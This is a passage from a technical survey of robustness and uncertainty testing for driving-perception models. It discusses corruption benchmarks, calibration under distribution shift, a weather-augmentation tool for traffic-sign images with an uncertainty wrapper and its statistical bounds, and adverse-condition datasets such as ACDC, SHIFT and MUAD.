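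Sharp shadows also look wrong in fog, so Sakaridis and colleagues selected overcast scenes in which their program had taken the fog colour from the sky. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images qualified. The 498 training images are enough for a small training set, but 52 validation images are very few for a test.

### From accuracy to uncertainty

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) used the same corruptions to test whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. If the two fall equally, the calibration error stays near zero at every corruption strength.

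They trained networks on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from ImageNet. They then tested them on 16 corruptions at five strengths, 80 damaged versions of each test set. The main methods they compared were:

- **Plain network:** the highest softmax probability serves as the confidence.
- **Temperature scaling:** Ovadia and colleagues fitted the correction on clean validation images.
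- **Dropout:** the network classifies each image many times with different random parts switched off, and the outputs are averaged.
- **Deep ensemble:** this one has ten networks.
- **Variational inference:** the network learns a range of plausible values for its weights instead of a single value for each.

They also tried cheaper versions that apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

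Every method's calibration got worse as the damage got stronger. The table gives the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the damaged versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
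| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly damaged images, but its error grew quickly as the damage increased, because it applies the same correction to every image, however unfamiliar. Ensembles remained the most reliable as damage increased. Their networks tend to give different answers for unfamiliar images, and averaging those answers lowers the confidence. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger groups. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage does not come from size alone.

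Ovadia and colleagues also write that dropout consistently performed better than temperature scaling. Their ECE figures, which measure how closely confidence matches accuracy, support this, but their ImageNet Brier scores, which assess the predictions as a whole, do not. The median Brier score (summed over all classes, lower is better) was 0.667 for ensembles, 0.726 for temperature scaling, 0.733 for the plain network and 0.754 for dropout.

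The ranking also depended on the dataset. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method when the images were clean but had by far the best Brier score when they were strongly rotated or shifted. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet.

Later results on satellite and medical images in *Beyond Accuracy* and *MVC-Bench* support the warning that a correction suited to familiar images may not suit others.

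However, Ovadia and colleagues trained their image models from scratch, so their figures may overstate the calibration errors of the better-calibrated pretrained models that Roschewitz and colleagues tested. The advice to check calibration on shifted images still holds.

### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests apply one corruption at a time, but a rainy night combines darkness, reflections and drops on the lens. Berghoff and colleagues show why this matters. Their robustness score was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for rescaling it and 85.5% for both together. At least 100 − 5.3 − 7.0 = 87.7% of the images must have withstood each disturbance alone. So at least 2.2% of them failed only when the two were combined, and no test of single disturbances could have found these failures. (Later traffic-sign datasets combine several deficits and choose them by how often they occur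 together.)

Fog in Foggy Cityscapes is measured by visibility in metres, but the strength of most other corruptions has no unit. Temel and colleagues set the levels of CURE-TSD by eye, so that level 1 does not affect how well a person can see the signs and level 5 makes small, distant signs almost invisible. Level 3 rain therefore has no equivalent in millimetres per hour, and it may differ in severity from level 3 snow.

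The amount of pixel change is not a reliable measure of how much a corruption harms a detector. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors performed slightly better on corruptions that changed the image more. Fog changes every pixel but leaves outlines intact, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels but greatly reduces performance.

The average scores also don't account for how often each corruption occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by their approximate real-world frequency, but their benchmark gives all 15 the same weight. The weighting can change which model ranks higher. In Kamann and Rother's results, DeepLabv3+ scores 39.5% and GSCNN 36.7% if fog and Gaussian noise count equally. If fog is ten times as common as noise, GSCNN scores 62.2% and DeepLabv3+ 59.6%.

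Strong damage can also leave nothing to recognize. A codec error may move a stop sign entirely out of its crop while the label is still "stop", so the model's measured accuracy falls because of an error that no model or person could avoid. This matters less for tests of uncertainty, because a model can still respond correctly to an unreadable sign by giving low confidence. Researchers can show the same damaged images to people to find out how much of an accuracy loss is avoidable.

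### Corruptions that models have already seen

ImageNet-C was designed to test models on damage absent from their training data. Many current models learn from billions of images collected from the web, where blur, noise and JPEG artefacts are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, one such collection, and easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. A high score may therefore mean only that a model was trained on similar images.

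LAION-C uses six new distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, one breaks it into bent vertical lines, and another covers it with unrelated image patches. Recent models' scores had levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. A large model with 99.8% accuracy on clean images correctly classified 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images covered with patches.

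A model may score poorly on a distortion because the distortion destroys information, not because it is new to the model. Li and colleagues checked this by training the same model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose to 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the patches, so the images still contained much of the information. They also compared image features and found that LAION-C is further from the web images than ImageNet-C is (a distance of about 70 versus 40).

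Nineteen people classified the same kinds of images in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, although people did better on images with the most severe vertical lines. The models' mistakes were only weakly consistent with people's mistakes, so the models and people probably relied on different clues.

A driving model benefits from having seen rain and blur in training, and testing it with rain is still useful because the car will encounter rain. The overlap between training and test corruptions mainly weakens the inference from known damage to unknown damage. LAION-C tests that inference better, but no road camera will produce its mosaics. Researchers still use the older corruptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applies them to Cityscapes, and *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines whether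 the resulting scores carry over to natural images.

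## Weather, place and time of day added to traffic-sign images, from 2019

Most corruption tests ignore which quality deficits occur together and how common each one is. *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (Jöckel and Kläs, 2019) presents a tool that accounts for both. It picks a time, a place and the weather from German records, works out which deficits would occur under those conditions and adds them to a GTSRB image.

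The tool also stores the conditions with each image as labels, which GTSRB lacks. Researchers at the same institute, Fraunhofer IESE in Kaiserslautern, then used these labels to estimate how likely a sign classifier is to be wrong.

### Nine steps to build the tool

1. **Define the component and its target application scope.** The component classifies traffic signs in passenger vehicles on public roads in Germany, at any time of year or day. Besides the camera image, it may use sensors for rain, brightness, temperature, speed and position.
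2. **List the quality deficits.** Some affect the sign (dirt, snow, stickers, faded colours, damage), some the surroundings (darkness, rain, haze, shadows, a branch in front of the sign) and some the camera (drops or steam on the lens, glare, motion blur, poor focus).
3. **Find what causes each deficit or makes it stronger.** The causes include position, time, weather, light and the speed of the car. Jöckel and Kläs left out anything that only makes a sign harder to find, because GTSRB images are already cropped.
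4. **Arrange the causes in a graph.** An arrow from one cause to another means "influences", and the arrows never form a loop.
5. **Attach probabilities to the arrows.** These come from public data where possible and from expert estimates elsewhere.
6. **Review existing ways of drawing each deficit.** Jöckel and Kläs wanted nearly photorealistic results, but decided against image-generating networks because their quality was unstable.
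7. **Fix the order of drawing.** The sign comes first, then the surroundings, then the camera.
8. **Program the deficits** so that the causes control their appearance. For example, dirt on a sign in a forest is greenish.
9. **Simulate the other sensors,** including their typical errors.

Once finished, the tool draws a random situation setting, derives the deficits and their strengths from it, applies them to an image, and saves the result with its metadata.

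### From time and place to rain and dirt

The graph starts with time and position. Time directly influences the weather and the traffic, and it influences the light partly through weather and traffic. Position determines the type of road and whether a tunnel, tall buildings, a forest or a hill shades the sign. Time and position together determine how much traffic there is.

The tool follows the arrows when it draws a setting:

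p(setting) = p(time) × p(place | time) × p(weather | time, place) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor comes from statistics on when people drive. The second comes from traffic data, which the tool combines with OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world. The third comes from historical records of the Deutscher Wetterdienst, the German weather service. These records show, for example, how likely it is that the temperature exceeds 30 °C at a certain place at 3 p.m. on the 143rd day of the year. No such records exist for the amount of dirt on traffic signs, so experts have to estimate it.

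Drawing each deficit independently would give the wrong combinations. If it rains during 10% of driving time, and the lens steams up in 30% of rainy images and 2% of dry ones, rain and steam occur together in 3% of images. Steam occurs in 4.8% of all images, so independent draws would produce the combination in only 0.48%, about a sixth of the true rate. They would also produce impossible images, such as low sun behind a sign at midnight.

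### One image on a rainy night

Suppose the tool has picked a daytime GTSRB image of a speed limit sign, and the random setting is 10 p.m. in November on a country road through a forest, with 4 mm of rain per hour, a side wind and a car travelling at 80 km/h. The sun is down, so the tool rules out backlight from the sun. It adds dirt on the sign, darkness, rain, steam on the lens and motion blur.

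Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, in *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, explain how the drawing works. Each deficit has an opacity layer, which determines where and how strongly it covers the image, and a colour layer. For each pixel,

new colour = opacity × deficit colour + (1 − opacity) × old colour.

The GrabCut algorithm separates the sign from the background, using the shape that the sign's class implies, here a circle. A random pattern with natural-looking patches then determines where the dirt lies. If the dirt has a brightness of 60 and an opacity of 0.5, a white part of the sign with a brightness of 220 darkens to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 220 = 140.

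Darkness dims the image, but German signs have a reflective coating that shines in headlights. The tool therefore keeps a reflection mask, which marks the reflective pixels, and reduces the reflection where it has added dirt. It then adds different rain streaks to each image. The amount of rain determines their number, length and thickness, and the wind and the car's movement determine their slant.

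Steam on the camera lens would look light grey by day, but the tool makes it darker here because little light reaches the lens. The tool adds motion blur by blending the image with a slightly shrunken copy of itself, which looks like a zoom.

The label is still "speed limit". The tool also records simulated readings from the car's other sensors. The rain sensor might show 3.7 mm per hour instead of 4, and the GPS position is shifted by a random error with a standard deviation of about 8 metres. An uncertainty estimator trained on these readings learns from imperfect measurements like those it would get in a car.

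### What the first version left open

Nobody had measured which strength setting of the rain effect corresponds to 4 mm of rain, and Jöckel and Kläs list this as future work. The weather records supply a realistic amount of rain, but if the program draws it too faintly, the test images will still be too easy. The companion paper by Jöckel and colleagues, for example, labels 11.1 mm per hour "light rain", although meteorologists would usually call that heavy.

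Jöckel and Kläs had also not yet checked whether the images looked real enough and covered all relevant deficits, or whether artificial rain reduces a model's accuracy as much as natural rain. Their evidence at this stage was that the results looked authentic.

The first version could add seven deficits to an image: the five in the example, plus backlight and dirt on the lens. It could not add snow, which was on the original list, though the target application scope includes winter. Damaged signs and branches in front of a sign are even harder to add, because the program would have to fill in the background behind a missing piece or insert a new object. The tool had no distance data, so it set the length of the rain streaks from the size of the sign.

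The tool adds its deficits on top of any rain or blur already in the original GTSRB images, so an image with the metadata "no rain" may contain real rain. It can also double a deficit, for instance by blurring an image that was already blurred. Jöckel and Kläs allow deficits to be left out if a dataset already contains them at a realistic rate, but those rates are unknown for GTSRB because its images aren't labeled for deficits.

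### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed a way to use such metadata. Their wrapper is a separate component that treats the classifier as a black box. It does not change the classifier's answer, but attaches an estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong. It considers three sources of uncertainty:

- **Model fit:** the classifier makes some errors even on good images, which an ordinary test measures.
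- **Input quality:** rain, darkness or a dirty lens makes errors more likely.
- **Scope compliance:** the car may be somewhere the classifier was not built for.

Kläs and Jöckel's poster *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* gives three cases in which a classifier reports "speed limit 50". The required confidence in the wrapper's estimates is 99.99%.

| GPS position | Rain sensor | Stated risk of error |
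|---|---|---|
| Mannheim, Germany | 0 mm/h | Below 0.2% |
| Mannheim, Germany | 7 mm/h | Below 1.7% |
| New York | 0 mm/h | Up to 100% |

The classifier gives the same answer each time, and its confidence might be the same too. The wrapper can distinguish the cases because it has information that is not in the image.

The wrapper estimates the effect of input quality with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the deficits. The first question might be whether it is dark, and the next whether rain exceeds a certain amount. Each path ends in a leaf, which groups images taken under similar conditions. A domain expert can read the tree and object if a question makes no sense.

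Groß and colleagues built such a tree for GTSRB in 2023. By then the tool could draw nine deficits, with haze added and backlight split into natural and artificial. They took these steps:

1. Apply each deficit to the training images at low, medium and high strength, so that rare deficits are well represented.
2. Grow the tree on these images, with at most eight questions on any path. At each point, choose the question that best separates the classifier's errors from its correct answers.
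3. Apply random settings from a pool of 2.7 million to the calibration images, so that they reflect ordinary driving.
4. Send these images through the tree and merge leaves until each contains at least 200.
5. Count the classifier's errors in each leaf and compute an upper bound on the error rate.

The training images can be unrepresentative because they only determine the questions, while the calibration images determine the probabilities.

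### The bound in each leaf

Suppose a leaf contains 200 calibration images and the classifier got all of them right. The bound p is the highest error rate compatible with this result, calculated as for a perfect score on the GTSRB test set but with a confidence of 99.9% instead of 95%:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.001, so p = 1 − 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 0.034.

The wrapper would state a risk of 3.4%. If the leaf contains errors, the same method finds the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer is 0.1%. Statisticians call this value a Clopper–Pearson bound.

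| Images in the leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 11.6% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 7,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

A tree with more splits can describe the conditions more precisely, but each leaf then has fewer images and a higher bound.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals rather than the narrower Wilson intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals reach the stated confidence at every sample size, while Wilson intervals can fall short. *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* (2024) also uses Clopper–Pearson bounds where overstating a risk is better than understating it.

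The 99.9% confidence applies to each leaf separately. A tree with eight questions per path can have up to 256 leaves, so the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 256 × 0.1%, or about 26%. To be 99.9% confident in all 256 bounds at once, the wrapper would have to use a bound of about 6% instead of 3.4% for a leaf with 200 images and no errors.

On the GTSRB test images, the classifier of Groß and colleagues was wrong in 7.89% of cases. The single-image wrapper had a Brier score of 0.0661, compared with a variance of 0.0726. Its resolution was 0.0075, so the deficits explained only about a tenth of the variance. Most errors must depend on something else, such as the individual sign or the random details of the rain. But the wrapper rarely understated the risk. Its overconfidence was 0.000007, about what one would get by understating the risk by 0.8 percentage points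 in a tenth of all cases. (Groß and colleagues also extended the wrapper to series of images.)

### Comparisons with other estimates

Developers could also use uncertainty estimates from the model itself. In 2021, the two researchers behind the augmentation tool compared the wrapper with deep ensembles. Summarizing that comparison in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) write that the wrapper was especially useful under poor conditions, such as limited training data. An ensemble needs several networks and gives no statistical guarantee, but it doesn't need a rain sensor or a list of deficits, so it may react to a problem that nobody thought of.

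Gerber and colleagues tried several ways to smooth abrupt jumps in the risk estimates of decision trees. In one of their illustrations, the tree has a boundary at 4.5, so the estimated risk jumps from 10% to 60% when a factor changes from 4.49 to 4.52. A random forest averages many trees, while fuzzy and soft trees send an image down several branches at once and weight the results. In one example, a pedestrian 8.76 metres away counts half as "near" and half as "medium", and the estimated risk is a weighted average over three leaves: 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.27.

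They tested these methods on pedestrian detection in the CARLA simulator, with weather drawn from ten years of German records:

| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.1218 | 0.1211 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.1191 | 0.0065 | 0.1126 | 0.0592 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.1357 | 0.0125 | 0.1232 | 0.0762 |
| Soft tree | 0.1624 | 0.00001 | 0.1624 | 0.1066 |

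Gerber and colleagues conclude that the random forest is slightly better overall but much less reliable, which makes it unattractive for safety. This conclusion is doubtful, because splitting the Brier score into components depends on grouping images with the same stated risk. A decision tree has few leaves, so its groups are large, while a smooth method gives almost every image its own value. A group of one image has an error rate of 0 or 1, so unspecificity falls to zero and the whole Brier score appears as unreliability, even for a well-calibrated method. The soft tree shows this pattern. The Brier scores don't depend on the grouping, and they show a small advantage for the random forest and a clear disadvantage for the soft tree. Sorting the estimates into equally wide groups first would give a fairer comparison of reliability.

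Conformal prediction also offers a statistical guarantee, but for a set of answers instead of a single one. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), the wrapper gave the most reliable risk estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For sets of answers, combining the two methods worked best. The combination adapted the size of the set to the difficulty of the image, and its coverage was closest to the guaranteed level under different conditions. Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) found that conformal prediction with state-of-the-art models on ImageNet did not give guarantees strong enough for safety-critical use.

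All three comparisons that involve the wrapper come from the institute that developed it. An independent test on recorded weather would be stronger evidence.

### Outside the intended scope

The tree's bounds apply only within the target application scope. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside it, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, that every answer there is wrong. If r is the bound from the leaf and s is the probability that the car is out of scope, the total risk is

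r × (1 − s) + s.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a system may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs, with a confidence of 99.99%. In a test with 100,000 stop-sign images, this allows fewer than 149 misses. If the car is out of scope 0.05% of the time, for instance because it has crossed into France or because Germany has redesigned its signs, the test has to show a miss rate of at most 0.15%.

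A GPS check recovers some of this margin. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and that GPS detects 99% of it, which raises the permitted miss rate to about 0.175% by the same formula. Wrong labels have a larger effect. If 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and each hides a miss, the limit in the original test falls from 149 misses to 64.

SafeML, a method for monitoring models in use, is meant to detect departures from the scope that GPS cannot detect. It collects a batch of images and measures the distance between their features and those of the training images. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) turned this distance into a number between 0 and 1 that a wrapper could use. They tested it on GTSRB in batches of 50 images, with a network that was 99.6% accurate on clean images. They added fog and frost to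 some of the images and fitted a curve relating the distance to the network's error rate.

They then rejected every batch with an estimated error rate above 50%. A batch is bad if the network misread more than half of its images. These results are for Cramér–von Mises, one of their six distance measures.

| Damage in the test images | Bad batches rejected | Bad batches missed | Good batches rejected |
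|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Motion blur and poor focus | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The method still found bad batches when the damage was new, but it raised more false alarms. Each test had only eight bad batches, so the numbers are rough. Even for the perfect result in the last row, the true miss rate could be as high as 31% (with 95% confidence).

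The test also treats fog as outside the scope, whereas Jöckel and Kläs include all German weather in their scope and would treat fog as a quality deficit. A developer can choose either treatment but has to do so before combining the two methods, or the same fog could be counted twice.

The batch size limits how quickly SafeML can respond. The GTSRB team encountered roughly 240 signs per hour, so it takes about 12 minutes to pass 50 different ones. Using several frames of each sign would fill the batch sooner, but a batch with only two or three signs differs from the training data in any weather.

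Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a final safeguard, but they would not yet use a detection rate in a safety calculation, because no representative sample of out-of-scope images exists to measure it. They do accept GPS, because developers can estimate how often cars cross a border. The scope check has had little testing as part of a wrapper. Groß and colleagues left it out because all their images were within scope.

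### Whether 28 copies count as 28 samples

The leaf bounds assume independent images. In the original procedure of Jöckel and Kläs, the tool uses each image only once. Groß and colleagues had 392 series of images for calibration, each showing one physical sign, and made 28 copies of every series with different settings. They used ten successive images from each copy, for a total of 392 × 28 × 10 = 109,760 images.

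They acknowledge that errors within a series depend on one another, but do not discuss the copies. How much the data can prove depends on which of these units count as independent:

| Independent unit | Number | Upper bound at 99.9% if there were no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | 109,760 | 0.006% |
| Every copy of a series | 10,976 | 0.06% |
| Every physical sign | 392 | 1.7% |

The right choice depends on the cause of the errors. If the classifier fails because of heavy rain, 28 copies with different weather provide new information, but if it fails because the original sign is overexposed, like the yellow diamond that the winner of the 2011 competition misclassified, the sign is overexposed in all 28 copies. Real errors have both causes. Under the formula used earlier for tracks, if the errors in two copies of a sign have a correlation of 0.1, the 28 copies are equivalent to 28 /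 (1 + 27 × 0.1) ≈ 7.6 independent ones.

The ten images within a copy tend to end up in the same leaf, because most deficits stay the same throughout a series. A leaf with 200 images might therefore contain only 20 copies. If the classifier always gets a copy entirely right or entirely wrong, the bound for such a leaf without errors is 29% instead of 3.4%.

The test results are more reassuring than this extreme case. Groß and colleagues used different physical signs for calibration and testing, and the wrapper's stated risks were still high enough on average. But both sets contain the same artificial weather, so this result supports the statistics but doesn't show that the artificial rain is realistic. Recomputing the bounds many times from random samples of whole signs would show directly how much they vary.

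The same problem occurs in medical data. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied the wrapper to a blood-cell classifier. They correctly kept each donor's cells in the same set, but the 2.3 million measurements used for calibration came from only 33 people. If the classifier worked perfectly for some donors and failed for others, finding no failures among 33 donors would only show, with 99% confidence, that it fails for fewer than 13% of people.

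Altered copies of the same signs cannot replace new signs when the required miss rate is very low. To show a miss rate below 0.2% with 99.99% confidence, as in the stop-sign example, a classifier would have to recognize about 4,600 independent stop signs without a miss. GTSRB has 1,728 signs across all classes.

### What standards and the law require

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, was still a proposal when Kläs and colleagues wrote about safety arguments in 2022. The International Organization for Standardization published it in 2024. Under the specification, manufacturers should derive dataset requirements from the system's safety requirements and check whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will work.

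Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the geographical and other settings in which the system is meant to be used. The article does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

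Neither text sets a minimum number of signs or a rule for counting augmented copies. A manufacturer that uses a tool like the one from Fraunhofer IESE can document its assumptions about time, place and weather, and an inspector can compare them with public records. The inspector would still need recordings of real rain to judge whether the rain added to the images is strong enough.

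## Recorded and simulated changes of weather, light and place, from 2020

Testing a network on clear photographs with rain added by software cannot show whether real rain does the same harm. Researchers can instead record bad conditions on the road, which gives them real rain but little control over its strength, the place or the traffic. They can also render whole scenes in a simulator, where they can set every condition exactly, but a network may respond differently to rendered images than to real ones.

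### WildDash and its hazards

WildDash, released in 2018, is a small collection of difficult driving images from around the world. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) describes it as the first dataset to target conditions in which segmentation models are expected to fail, such as underexposure, motion blur and particles in the air. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018) reports 70 validation and 156 test images in ten groups of hazards, which also include lens distortion and interference from the windscreen. This grouping lets a developer see which hazard causes a model's errors. According to *MSeg* (2021), the official score combines the results for the separate hazards.

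Fifteen of the WildDash test images are "negatives", which *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) treats as entirely outside the domain of road driving. A model gets credit for a pixel in these images if it chooses either the best-fitting Cityscapes class or void, so both "person" and "void" are correct for a person in a living room. WildDash therefore gave credit for rejecting unfamiliar content before most benchmarks for unknown objects existed.

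### ACDC

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) count only 10 foggy, 13 night, 13 rainy and 26 snowy images in WildDash, too few to compare the conditions with one another. Their dataset, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), has 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night. They recorded it in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside. It uses the 19 Cityscapes classes, so researchers can test a network trained on Cityscapes without changing it.

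They made each labelled image in five steps:

1. Drive a route in one bad condition and keep only the parts of the video where that condition is intense.
2. Drive the same route by day in clear weather.
3. Match the two recordings by GPS, so that each bad image has a clear view of roughly the same scene.
4. Label the bad image on its own, leaving blank every pixel whose class is in doubt.
5. Use the clear view and the original video to fill the blanks and correct mistakes.

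The pixels whose label changed in step 5 form the "invalid" mask. In one snowy image, for example, the annotator could not identify a patch of ground at first, but the clear view showed that it was road. Cityscapes excludes such pixels as void, but ACDC keeps them and records that people could not identify them from the image alone. Pixels that remained unclear even in step 5 have no label. Annotation took 3.3 hours per image, about twice as long as for Cityscapes.

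ACDC's training, validation and test images come from separate places, and any two images from one recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, so the images are more independent than ordinary video frames. Because the team selected intense weather, an error rate on ACDC does not estimate the error rate on an average rainy drive.

The dataset also has no rainy nights, because each recording shows a single condition. *BTSeg* (2023) describes the ACG benchmark, a test set of 922 images, some of which show combined conditions such as rain at night. The images come from WildDash 2, BDD100K and two collections of real fog.

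### How far accuracy fell

HRNet, a segmentation network, has an average IoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes. When Sakaridis and colleagues tested the Cityscapes version on ACDC, it scored 35.3%. The older RefineNet did better:

| Condition | RefineNet, trained on Cityscapes | HRNet, trained on Cityscapes | HRNet, trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 46.4% | 38.4% | 74.7% |
| Night | 29.0% | 20.6% | 65.3% |
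| Rain | 52.6% | 44.8% | 77.7% |
| Snow | 43.3% | 35.1% | 76.3% |
| All | 43.7% | 35.3% | 75.0% |

Training on ACDC recovered 39.7 of the 45.1 points that HRNet had lost, or 88%, so the images must still contain most of the information the network needs. In the BDD100K experiment described earlier, training on dark images recovered only about a third of the loss, but that experiment used a different task and a much milder shift. HRNet trained on both datasets scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so adding ACDC to the training data did not make it worse in good weather.

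The fall from 80.4% to 35.3% reflects differences in camera and roads between Cityscapes and ACDC, as well as the weather. Another network, DeepLabv3+, improved from 25.0% to 40.7% at night after training only on ACDC's fog images, all taken by day. It may have learned from the fog images to cope with low contrast, but it had probably also adapted to the camera and to Swiss streets.

Labels for the paired clear images would separate these causes, but ACDC was published with labels only for the images taken in adverse conditions. The pairs also differ in camera position as well as weather, because the camera sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, and in front of it in clear weather.

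Labelling is slow, so researchers have developed methods that adapt a network to new conditions using unlabelled images. Sakaridis and colleagues took eight methods that had worked well for adapting from computer-generated to real streets and tested them on ACDC. Only two scored higher than the unadapted network, which scored 38.0%. The best scored 45.7%, below the 47.1% that the same network scored after training on 100 labelled ACDC images.

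### Scoring confidence against the mask

Sakaridis and colleagues use the invalid mask to test whether a network is uncertain about the same pixels as the human annotators. The network gives each pixel a class and a confidence. They then apply a series of confidence thresholds between 0 and 1. At each threshold, pixels with lower confidence count as predicted invalid, which raises the score if the mask also marks them invalid and lowers it if not. The final score is the average over all thresholds. For a network with 100% confidence everywhere, it equals the ordinary IoU.

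The comparison covered three networks in four conditions, giving 12 cases. Using the softmax probability as the confidence gave a lower score than a constant confidence of 100% in ten cases, the same score in one and a higher score in one. Over all conditions, DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0% with constant confidence, 67.8% with softmax confidence and 73.3% with confidence taken from the human mask.

Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is not a good proxy for confidence. However, the score is harsh and does not measure calibration. If a network labels a readable pixel correctly with 80% confidence, the pixel counts against it at every threshold above 0.8, or a fifth of all thresholds. Even a perfectly calibrated network would lose points this way, because 80% is the correct confidence when it is right on 80% of such pixels.

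### Traffic signs in low sun

A low sun can hide a sign from a camera even on a dry, clear day. *GLARE* presents 2,157 images of American traffic signs in sun glare, divided into 41 classes. The team recorded about 40 hours of dashcam video around Orlando, Florida, but only 189 clips, totaling 18 minutes, showed a sign and sun glare together. The team took every fifth frame from these clips, keeping at most 30 images of any one sign.

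They trained seven detectors on LISA, which has no strong glare, on GLARE, or on both, and tested them on signs in glare. These are the averages over the seven detectors:

| Training images | mAP at an IoU of 0.5 | mAP averaged over IoUs of 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 34.7 | 19.4 |
| GLARE | 59.2 | 39.6 |
| Both | 67.9 | 45.3 |

(The paper prints 42.3 for the last figure, but the results for the single detectors average 45.3.)

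The detectors trained on LISA do badly, but glare is only one possible reason. LISA's images come from different cameras and roads, and the study does not test the detectors on glare-free images from Orlando, although 300 of the 463 recorded videos contained no glare.

The training set also gives the GLARE detectors an advantage. About half of the sign types occur in only one video, so for some of them the training and test images come from the same drive. Because each image has only one labelled sign, correctly detecting a second one counts as a false alarm.

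### SHIFT and gradual change

A simulator can repeat a drive in any weather and label every frame perfectly. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) contains 4,850 driving sequences rendered in CARLA, with 2.5 million labelled frames. The sequences vary in cloud, rain, fog, time of day and the number of vehicles and pedestrians. Conditions stay constant in 4,250 sequences and change gradually in the other 600, for instance from day to night or from clear to foggy, before changing back. Some of these 600 are 10 or 100 times as long as the basic ones, so the same change happens more slowly.

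Sun and colleagues trained networks on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions:

| Condition | Segmentation (average IoU) | Object detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 83.6% | 46.9% |
| Overcast | 79.4% | 41.1% |
| Fog | 62.4% | 21.0% |
| Rain | 54.6% | 41.3% |
| Night | 42.8% | 15.4% |

Rain lowered the segmentation network's score by 29 points but the detector's by fewer than six, while fog cut the detector's score by more than half. A developer therefore cannot use one task's ranking of dangerous conditions for another.

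The gradual sequences make it possible to test networks that keep learning during driving. Sun and colleagues used TENT, a method that adjusts the network on each new frame without labels. The network became better at segmenting dark scenes as night fell. When daylight returned, it did not regain its original daytime accuracy, a fault that a test ending at night would have missed. They conclude that such a network would not be safe to use in the conditions it was first trained for.

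### MUAD and the sources of uncertainty

Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MUAD*, designed their dataset to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Its 10,413 computer-generated street scenes show day and night. The 3,912 training and validation images contain only normal weather and omit nine classes, including bicycles, cows and garbage bags. The 6,501 test images form seven subsets:

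| | No unknown objects | With unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weather | 551 | 1,668 |
| Normal weather, sun overhead | 102 | – |
| Medium fog, rain or snow | 605 | 1,552 |
| Strong fog, rain or snow | 602 | 1,421 |

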